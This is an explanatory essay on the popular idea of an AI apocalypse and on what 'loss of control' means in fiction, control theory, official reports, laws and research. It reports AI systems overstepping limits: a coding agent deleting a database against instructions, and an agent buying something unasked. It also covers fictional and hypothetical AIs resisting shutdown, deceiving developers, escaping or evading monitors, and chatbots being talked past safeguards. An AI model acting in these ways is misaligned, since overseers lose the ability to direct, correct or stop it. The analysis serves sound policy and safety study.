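# AI Apocalypse and the Meaning of Loss of Control

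## The popular picture of an AI apocalypse and the question it raises

An AI apocalypse is an imagined catastrophe in which artificial intelligence destroys humanity or deprives it of control over its future. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that becomes smarter than they are and turns on them. Nobody can switch it off, and humanity ends, often in a nuclear war. *The Terminator* (1984) has nearly all of these elements. Skynet, a defence computer, sees people as a lethal threat as soon as it becomes self-aware, and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them.

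The popular picture of an AI apocalypse is older than the computer. In recent years governments have begun to discuss a related but more sober idea, which they call "loss of control". It is hard to say how much the two have in common, partly because the popular picture combines several claims: that the machine is smarter than people, that it is hostile, that people can do nothing to stop it, and that the result is an apocalypse. Some of these claims can be true without the others, and even in fiction they usually don't all appear together.

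### From Butler to the films

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published an article called "Darwin among the Machines". Butler argued that machines evolve, as the watch had from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He thought people were building their own successors, which would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth". Three chapters of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) present "The Book of the Machines", a fictional treatise that compares some twenty million years of conscious life with the progress machines had made in the last thousand. The treatise concludes that it would be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud", and the people of Erewhon ban machinery. The danger in the book is that machines will gain supremacy by improving faster than people do, without any machine rebelling.

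Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, took up Butler's idea in two BBC radio talks in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the climax of each talk, and the two differ on whether people stay in control. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", first aired on 15 May, Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species, much as if the pig or the rat had overtaken them. Turing thought that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

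The other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", does not mention a power switch. Turing said that the machines would not die, that they would sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and that before long they would "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Commentators disagree about how seriously to take these remarks. An article from Oxford University Press (2018) reads them as satire on dystopian fears, and treats the mention of Butler as the signal that Turing was being ironic about the pig and the rat. But Butler and the pig come from different broadcasts, which weakens that evidence. Gonçalves accepts the irony but thinks it was aimed at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing believed such machines were possible and hoped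 they would help to spread power more widely. Either way, people who quote Turing as an early prophet of doom are stretching the text, because the passage about machines taking control mentions neither war nor extinction.

The violence came from fiction, and it came early. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and slaughter most of humanity. Later stories varied the formula a good deal:

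| Story | Why the machine acts | Can people stop it? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Its orders are to serve people and guard them from harm | No | People live on, safe and forbidden to do anything risky |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The computer HAL judges that the crew's plan to shut it down endangers the mission | Yes, an astronaut disconnects it | Most of the crew die |
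| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Its purpose is to prevent war | No | People live under the rule of defence computers |
| *WarGames* (1983) | It is playing out a nuclear war | No, but it gives up on finding that nobody can win | No war |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | It regards people as a threat | Yes, after a long war | Most of humanity dies |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | It has fought a war with people and needs a source of energy | Some people resist | Most people live in a simulation |

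In two of the six, a machine is at war with humanity. In two others, the machine does what its makers asked, and they hate the results. None ends in human extinction, because a plot needs people in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "good story bias". Writers choose scenarios that make good plots, so fiction is weak evidence of which scenarios are likely.

Researchers who take the danger seriously mostly do not attribute it to AI hating humans. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that the real risk was competence, not malice. He compared humanity's position to that of an anthill in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, even though they have nothing against ants.

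### The worry reaches officials

The word "control" was in diplomatic texts by November 2023, when the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, signed the Bletchley declaration. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Two years later, the head of a security service told an audience not to confuse the official worry with the film version.

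Sir Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave the service's annual threat update on 16 October 2025. He discussed AI near the end, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, according to the full text in the Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). He first described how people use AI. Would-be terrorists use it for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, and hostile states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. MI5 uses it too, for instance to find the one picture in a large collection that shows a gun. McCallum then turned to the future and to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

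McCallum immediately added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." He said AI might never "mean" us harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The press still invoked such scenarios. Insurance Journal (2025) mentioned a system that becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity, and The Independent (2025) wrote about "rogue" AI, a word McCallum had not used.

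McCallum's speech shares only one idea with the popular picture, that of systems people cannot keep under control. He set hostility aside and did not mention extinction or machines cleverer than people. He did not explain what harm would follow, or why a system no cleverer than its operators would be able to escape their control.

Parliament took up the phrase when Lord Fairfax of Cameron put down a question for debate on 8 January 2026 that quoted McCallum's warning and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate dates the concern to the early days of computer science, citing Turing's "heretical theory". It also allows that people might lose control simply because they stop exercising proper oversight.

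### Some terms

The discussion needs a small vocabulary, and the films blur most of it.

An AI system is a trained model together with the tools, data, instructions and permissions it runs with. These surroundings matter as much as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of a system with access to cloud computing, which has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

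A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers, users or society intend, and misalignment is the lack of that match. Misalignment does not require malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still find its way around, but it had learned to pursue the wrong thing. The researchers could not have seen this during training, because going to the coin and going to the spot looked identical.

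Misaligned behaviour can look like malice. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such output. It leaves open whether episodes like this foreshadow anything worse.

Self-awareness plays almost no part in the technical discussion, although in many films it is the moment when everything goes wrong. The nearest term is "situational awareness", a system's ability to access and use information about itself or its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this and related abilities purely by a system's observable behavior and makes no assumption about consciousness, so a system could be fully situationally aware without having any inner life.

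Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people in practically every cognitive task. This is a much stricter standard than outperforming them in some tasks, or even most.

The remaining terms describe outcomes. Extinction means that no people are left. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so it can happen even if people survive. Disempowerment is people's loss of the power to influence what happens to them, whether or not they survive. The inhabitants of *The Matrix* are alive but disempowered, and so are the people in *With Folded Hands*, even though they are very well cared for. Most writers would count permanent disempowerment of everyone as an existential catastrophe. A war that killed a hundred million people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

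### Three things "surpass human control" can mean

People often express the fear of an AI apocalypse by saying that machines will "surpass human control". The phrase is odd because one surpasses a rival or a record, and control is neither. Listeners have to work out for themselves what it means, and they interpret it in different ways.

Some take "loss of control" to mean that machines escape, so that people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. McCallum was talking about this kind of loss. Something can escape control without having any intelligence, as a forest fire does.

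Others hear a claim about ability, that machines will be better than people at the things people do. This has already happened in many fields, in some of them long ago. But greater ability doesn't by itself take control away from people. A chess program on an ordinary laptop can beat any living player, and its owner can still close it while it is winning. Turing's first broadcast describes the same situation on a larger scale, with machines that outthink the whole species and people who can still turn off the power.

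The phrase can also mean that machines come to make the decisions people used to make. Suppose a bank lets software decide who gets a loan. That moves a decision from people to a machine, even if the software is no better at it than the loan officers were and the bank can withdraw it at any time. The case gets harder if the bank has dismissed its loan officers and nobody left knows how to judge an application. The bank can still switch the software off, but it would have to stop lending. At some point people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over, and where that point lies depends on what control is.

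Much confused argument comes from switching between these meanings. Someone shows that AI will soon be more capable than people and concludes that it will escape. That may be true, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that capability alone is not enough. A system would also need a propensity to use its abilities against people's intentions, and much would depend on where its operators had deployed it: how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good also treated control as a separate condition from capability. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

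The same reasoning in reverse can lead sceptics to dismiss the risk too quickly, though this error gets less attention. A sceptic who doubts that machines will outthink people any time soon may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. That follows only if a disaster requires loss of control, and loss of control requires a machine smarter than people.

Both of the sceptic's claims are about what is necessary. A person could reject them and still accept that superior machines would take control if anyone built them.

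One of the two claims is that an AI catastrophe requires loss of control. This is false if AI could cause a catastrophe while people could still direct, correct and stop the systems involved. The other claim is that loss of control requires machines more capable than people. This is false if people could lose control of systems that are no more capable than they are.

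## What it is to be in control

A bank that can switch off its loan software but cannot lend without it has kept one kind of control and lost another. Distinguishing them requires an account of control that applies to machines, people and institutions. The simplest starting point is engineering, where control is a feedback loop.

### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat does this by sensing the temperature, comparing the reading with the target, and turning on the heating if the room is too cold. These steps are generally called sensing, decision-making and intervention, although the "decision" here is only a comparison of two numbers. The thermostat then repeats the loop, and its next reading includes the effect of the heating. A heater on a timer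 has no such loop, so it might keep the room comfortable for most of March but would keep heating during a heatwave.

Each step can fail while the others work. A thermostat beside a sunny window gives the wrong reading. A miswired one heats a room that is already hot. If the boiler is broken, the room stays cold even when the thermostat reads the temperature correctly and signals for heat at the right time.

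Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and an employee supervises it. The supervisor reads the agent's log, judges whether the payments look right, and can block a payment, change the agent's instructions or shut the agent down. Afterwards she checks whether the correction worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes such arrangements as a task layer, where the AI works, surrounded by an oversight layer, which monitors the work and intervenes in it. The agent runs its own loop of reading invoices, choosing what to do and paying. The supervisor's loop goes around the agent's and is usually much slower.

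Her job is harder than the thermostat's because the thermostat measures what it regulates, while she has to work out from a log whether the money went to the right place. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. If she doesn't know what a normal invoice looks like, she won't learn much from the log.

She may also see a bad payment only after the money has gone. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch in real time and can step in at once, from anticipatory oversight, in which they decide beforehand what the system may do. A £500 limit on each payment is anticipatory oversight. It works while the supervisor is asleep, but only against problems somebody foresaw.

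Safety engineers already analyse accidents as breakdowns in loops like these. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to achieve them reliably. A thermostat regulates an office's temperature, but few people would say that it is in control of the office, because it cannot decide that 18°C would be better. Goals that would come about without any action don't count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Travelling faster than light doesn't count either, because nobody could plausibly attain it. A lottery winner got what she wanted, but she was not in control because she could not do so reliably. The definition sets no threshold for "reliably",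 and it probably shouldn't, since a 95% success rate might be fine for an office printer and unacceptable for an aircraft engine.

Other definitions make control a relation between two things. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the states the first system wants. That is closer to what most people mean by controlling an AI. Chin and colleagues deliberately define being in control without specifying over what, pointing out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

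The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the bank. It has control over its software because it can stop the software, but it has lost control of its lending. A commuter is in the reverse position, since she has no control over the train but still gets to work reliably. Control of an AI system, meaning the ability to direct, correct and stop it, is therefore valuable mostly as a means to other goals, and it doesn't guarantee them.

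Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control. They often use a delivery company as their example, and it illustrates all four.

- **Setting and resetting goals.** If snow closes a road, the company has to be able to give up on delivering by noon and choose something else, such as sending the parcels another way or cancelling. A company that cannot abandon a hopeless plan is not in control, however efficiently it carries the plan out.
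- **A working loop.** The company has to know where its parcels are, decide what to do about the late ones, and be able to reach its drivers.
- **Requisite variety.** It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, whether that is one blizzard or forty small breakdowns on the same morning.
- **Sufficient goal alignment.** Drivers have goals of their own. These have to fit the company's goals where the two meet, and only there. A driver who spends the evenings learning the guitar is no problem.

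These conditions can conflict. More discretion helps a driver get around a closed road, but it also gives the driver more ways to act against the company's interests. Rules that keep drivers acting in the company's interests also take away some of their options. Anyone who sets an AI agent's permissions faces the same trade-off.

### How many responses are enough

The term "requisite variety" comes from a law Ashby published in 1956, in which "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can hit a system and its controller has 4 possible responses. Ashby assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. On that assumption, at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 distinct outcomes remain, however the controller picks its responses.

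Suppose a controller has four responses to twelve disturbances, and any two disturbances that meet the same response end in different outcomes. Each response can then turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, such as a room at 20°C. The four responses can therefore bring at most four disturbances to 20°C, and the other eight must end somewhere else, so the twelve disturbances lead to at least three outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs twelve responses. In logarithms, the law is that the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses, here log 12 − log 4 = log 3.

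This result follows from counting, so no invention will overturn it. But the assumption often fails. A room with thick walls stays at about the same temperature in many kinds of weather, even if nobody adjusts the heating. Suppose that under any given response, the twelve disturbances fall into groups of three with the same outcome. Each response can then handle three disturbances, and four responses may be enough for all twelve.

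*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica, calls this effect buffering and objects to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

Ashby's law alone therefore doesn't prove that a simple overseer cannot control a complex AI. One would also have to show that the AI's different behaviours call for different responses. Sometimes a single response, such as cutting the power, deals with many of them. But cutting the power only helps if people can manage with the system off, which was the bank's difficulty.

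Speed matters as well as number. Chin and colleagues note that a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless, however powerful the heating. If a reviewer can check 6 decisions an hour and a system makes 600, she checks 1% of them, and checking everything would take 100 reviewers. If 10 of the 600 decisions are bad and she picks her 6 at random, she has roughly a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. If 120 are bad, the chance is about 74%. Random checks tend to catch common faults but miss rare ones, which is a problem if the rare ones do the most damage. Software that picks out the 6 riskiest decisions would improve her odds, but her control would then depend on that software too.

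Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater, for example, may have settings that never let it run at full power. By their reasoning, an off switch that nobody dares to press should not count towards the variety of responses that matters for control.

### Four ways to obey an order

Directing an AI system means getting it to do what one asks, which it can do in more than one way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four kinds of control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" He calls one of them "aligned" control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renames it "intention-based" to avoid confusion with alignment in general.

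| Kind of control | What the car does | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | The passenger's words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | The passenger's words, plus common sense |
| Intention-based | Drives to the next rest stop, on the guess that the passenger needs a toilet | The car's model of what the passenger wants |
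| Delegated | Stops at a gym before the passenger has said anything, because a workout would do them good | The car's model of what is good for the passenger |

Literal obedience is dangerous, and some orders, such as "Disobey me", are impossible to obey fully. At the other extreme, a car that decides its passenger should go to the gym may well be right, but the passenger no longer controls the journey. Between these extremes, the more a system interprets its orders, the fewer stupid mistakes it makes and the harder it is to predict.

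Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety. People who keep control can give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI is in control, people are not. The argument relies on a very demanding standard. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety counts for nothing when humanity's existence is at stake. By that standard, nobody safely controls an ordinary car either. Chin and colleagues agree that absolute control is impossible, but they ask only for reliability, which is how people judge control of everything else. Yampolskiy's argument still leaves a trade-off between literal and sensible obedience, which people can settle differently for different decisions. A passenger might let the car guess which music to play but still want the brakes to respond to a plain command.

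### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have mostly approached control through questions about responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control but had not agreed on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the point that being "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information that would justify refusing.

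They propose two necessary conditions. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon must hold fire when children are present. Its record when there were no children is little evidence that it would. They illustrate the problem with an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

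The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, but it is outside meaningful human control because no single person meets both requirements.

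This account doesn't require a person to approve every action. A self-driving car that cannot handle cyclists could remain under control on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane. In Ashby's terms, the lane reduces the disturbances instead of adding responses. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is a large part of why she is guilty.

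The philosophers require that someone understand the system well enough to answer for it, and Chin and colleagues do not. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid without a fault for years, though no engineer understands how. The operators set their goals and reliably get them, which seems to count as control under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. It is not meaningful human control on the philosophers' account, because nobody understands the system well enough. That lack of understanding matters immediately to a court, but it may not matter to the operators until something unfamiliar happens and they have to correct the system themselves.

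### Alignment, oversight and ability

People often use "control" interchangeably with these three words, and each of them can be present without it.

Suppose researchers have a model that would steal data if it could. They run it on a computer with no network connection, read everything it produces and wipe it at the end of the day. The model is misaligned, but it is under control as long as the confinement holds. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, a forum post from 2023, compares this to parents who force a drug-addicted child into rehab and monitor them constantly.

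The post's opposite case is a child who has turned out just as the parents hoped, and who lives alone with a separate bank account. The AI equivalent would be a system that manages a region's water exactly as its people want and that nobody can stop. Uuk and colleagues would dispute this example, because they hold that perfect alignment is sufficient for control, though not necessary. Much of this disagreement is about what "alignment" includes. A system that robustly pursues everything people want will let them stop it if they want to be able to. A system aligned only with their wishes about water might not. The region would then get what it wants until its wishes change, when it could no longer reset the system's goals.

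It is easy to set up oversight without control, sometimes by accident. Suppose an employee watches a live feed of an agent's payments but has no permission to cancel any. She can sense and decide, but she cannot intervene. She meets all but the first of the four requirements that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

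Someone can also have the power and not really use it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) considers a person who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without any genuine judgement. Nothing happens without the click, but this person is not an overseer, because a script could do the clicking with the same results.

A person can control someone with superior ability. A hospital director who cannot perform heart surgery still decides how many operations the hospital will pay for, and can suspend the surgeon. To stay in control, she needs a working feedback loop, with results she can read, such as survival rates and the opinions of other surgeons, and measures that take effect. The surgeon's skill would threaten her control if it damaged that loop. If nobody else could tell a good operation from a bad one, for instance, she would have to rely on the surgeon's honesty. Trying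 to direct every incision would make things worse. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of the larger goal means giving up control of some details.

### Was anyone ever in control?

Some writers reject the idea of losing control to AI because they think people never had control. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this view, a society's politics and public debate reproduce themselves according to their own logic. An outsider can disturb these systems but never command them, so people only imagine that they control them.

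This objection has some merit, since nobody runs the world economy, and governments regularly miss the targets they set for the parts they do run. Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees and is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. The delivery company sets its prices but leaves the steering to its drivers. A driver can lose control on an icy bend while the company delivers nearly everything else on time, or drive perfectly for a company that is going bankrupt.

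"AI Apocalypse and the Meaning of Loss of Control" argues that Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control, which is to observe how a system works and shape its conditions, is very close to what the paper calls indirect control. The dispute is therefore partly about words. But the word "control" is worth keeping, because without it we can't easily distinguish a government that can influence its economy from one that cannot even collect taxes.

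The reply is less convincing for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues allow loose groups to have goals that nobody has stated. Mathematics, for instance, aims to find mathematical truths, which we can infer from what mathematicians do. It is much harder to infer a goal from the behaviour of eight billion people who want incompatible things. Someone who says that humanity will lose control might mean that everyone will, that most people will lose it to a few, or that governments will get worse at acting together. These are different events with different remedies, and none of them requires machines to end up in charge. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, and to systems far short of superintelligence.

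## What "loss of control" means in reports, laws and research

Nearly all official definitions of loss of control concern control of an AI system, which is separate from people's control of their own affairs. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often imply that losing the first leads to losing the second without explaining how. The narrower focus is practical because an official can find out whether anyone is able to stop a program much more easily than whether humanity still gets what it wants. But these definitions differ so much that a chatbot's mistake counts as a loss of control under one and falls far short of it under another.

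### Getting control back

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, defined loss of control narrowly. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the term means that at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and that people have "no clear path" to getting control back. This excludes a system that does only one job, such as steering a car, and a system that its developer no longer controls but a thief does.

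In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the first part and changed the second, so that regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". The same case can count as loss of control under one version but not the other. Suppose engineers could stop a system only by cutting off the electricity to half a continent. The 2026 wording covers this case, but it is doubtful whether the 2025 wording does, because the engineers have a clear path to regaining control, though a terrible one. Or suppose engineers have no idea on Monday how to remove a program, and find a cheap fix on Thursday. They had arguably lost control for three days by the 2025 wording, but never lost it by the 2026 wording.

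The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing one of these abilities is enough, and the definition does not require the loss to last. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired both international reports, also chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the difference between the definitions does not come from opposing groups of experts.

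Read literally, the Code's definition covers things that have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, give two examples. A coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. The user could not reliably direct the system in either case. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They are probably right. But people usually quote the definition without that qualification, and so get the wrong idea of what it covers.

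In other fields, a loss of control can last only a second. A driver who skids on ice has lost control even if she quickly regains it. Stix and colleagues found that aviation authorities use the term for a plane that departs from its intended flight path, and car safety regulators use it for a car that swerves from the driver's intended path. The two international reports differ in that they include the difficulty of recovery in their definitions.

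### Whether anyone has to be hurt

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury," but the statute does not define "loss of control". A company has 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

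Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a state that can lead to harm, from the harm itself. California's clause applies only once harm has occurred. If a model copied itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and then did nothing, that would be a serious hazard, but the clause would not make it reportable. Another clause might, if the model deceived its developer in order to escape, did so outside a test, and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Otherwise, the state might not hear about the escape. The largest companies must also plan for escapes in advance. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

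The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, uses a very similar list of incidents but does not require death or injury, so the harmless escape would count. The bill does not define "loss of control" either. In California, the injury requirement excludes nearly every trivial case. Without that requirement, which incidents count under the House bill would depend on how a regulator interprets the term.

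The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does have a definition, and it is the broadest of all. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
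- goes beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals other than the ones they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm. On a plain reading, the first six need not be harmful, though a lawyer might argue from the word "otherwise" that they must be. A recipe chatbot that answers a question about football has gone beyond its intended scope, so it meets the definition. Such a broad definition is more reasonable than it sounds because the bill is mainly about testing, and meeting the definition would not require anyone to declare an emergency. The bill would have the Department of Energy measure how likely advanced models are to behave in these ways.

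### Control or oversight, and whose?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an AI that is autonomous and general-purpose, with results that nobody intended and that could be catastrophic (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*).

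Oversight can lapse without any loss of control. If the supervisor of an AI agent that pays invoices is ill for a week and nobody fills in, the agent has no oversight that week, but she can still stop it when she returns. RAND's definition excludes this case as long as nothing terrible could follow from it. The definition does include cases where people watch everything a system does but cannot stop it, because their oversight does not constrain the system.

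The definitions also disagree about whose control matters. The international reports count a case as loss of control only if nobody is in control. The Senate bill refers to "designers or operators". Uuk and colleagues say developers lose control when they can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. If failing at either is enough, this definition could include systems that are under control. The programmers of a strong chess program, for example, cannot predict its moves but have it fully under control.

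These differences matter when people want incompatible things. If a criminal steals a model and uses it for fraud, the developer has lost control of that copy but the criminal has not, so by the standard of the international reports this is not loss of control. A more common case is a user who talks a chatbot into ignoring its developer's safety rules. *Signals in the Noise* treats a chatbot getting around a guardrail as technically a loss of control event. One policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date".

 

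The developer has lost some control here, but "loss of control" is an odd name for it because the user is getting exactly what they asked for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect loss of control from public sources, places such events on the same spectrum as the end of humanity.

None of these definitions requires a machine smarter than people. California's law and both bills focus on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, but that is a measure of size. Some researchers do require a certain level of ability. Stix and colleagues cite the Gladstone Action Plan, in which a system becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", and others who tie loss of control to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". This wording is sensible because how capable a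 system must be depends on how hard people have made it to escape.

### Active and passive, adversarial and accidental

In an active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's control, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In a passive loss, people hand over decisions or stop overseeing the systems properly. Uuk and colleagues suggest that people might do this because competitors are doing it or because the systems' decisions seem trustworthy.

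The wording of the 2026 international report covers both kinds of loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that their chapter on the subject deals only with the active kind. They discuss some similar scenarios elsewhere, under human autonomy. Someone who reads only that chapter could easily conclude that loss of control requires an AI that works against people.

An active loss can still begin with a person who designs or instructs a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues add that some people may want to free AI systems they have become emotionally attached to.

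*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between adversarial and accidental loss. In an adversarial loss, an advanced system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. An accidental loss results from how systems and institutions interact. People may come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot switch it off, or many agents may interact too fast for anyone to intervene. Agents might also compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply. That last case doesn't fit the active and passive categories well, because the agents are acting but not resisting anyone.

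Gruetzemacher draws the distinction because the two cases need different responses. An adversary adapts to whatever people do, so people need measures they can escalate, from closer monitoring to isolating networks and, at the extreme, shutting down power stations. They must also get rid of the system before lifting these measures, in case hidden copies start up again. An accident needs circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the trouble ends once the systems stop reacting to each other. The argument for circuit breakers is convincing for agents competing for electricity, but less so for a society that depends on AI, because the breakers would cut connections that people rely on to live.

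Gruetzemacher also separates the two cases in the 2026 definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for doing it. If it would be impossible, such a plan won't help, and governments can only prepare beforehand, for instance by making sure that people can always shut down power plants by hand. But nobody may know at the start of an incident which case it is, so governments would have to begin responding before they could classify it.

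### Apollo Research's three degrees

Older writing on AI safety mostly treated control as something people either have or have lost. Stix and colleagues replace this with a scale:

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | The agent that deleted a database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people slowly recover them |
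| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm | Human extinction |

They arrived at the scale by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, most of which did not use the phrase "loss of control". They looked for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause an outcome, and kept the 40 that met at least one of four definitions, including the EU Code's and the Senate bill's. Of these, 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

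Stix and colleagues then placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used money as a stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100 where 0 is $1 and 100 is $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

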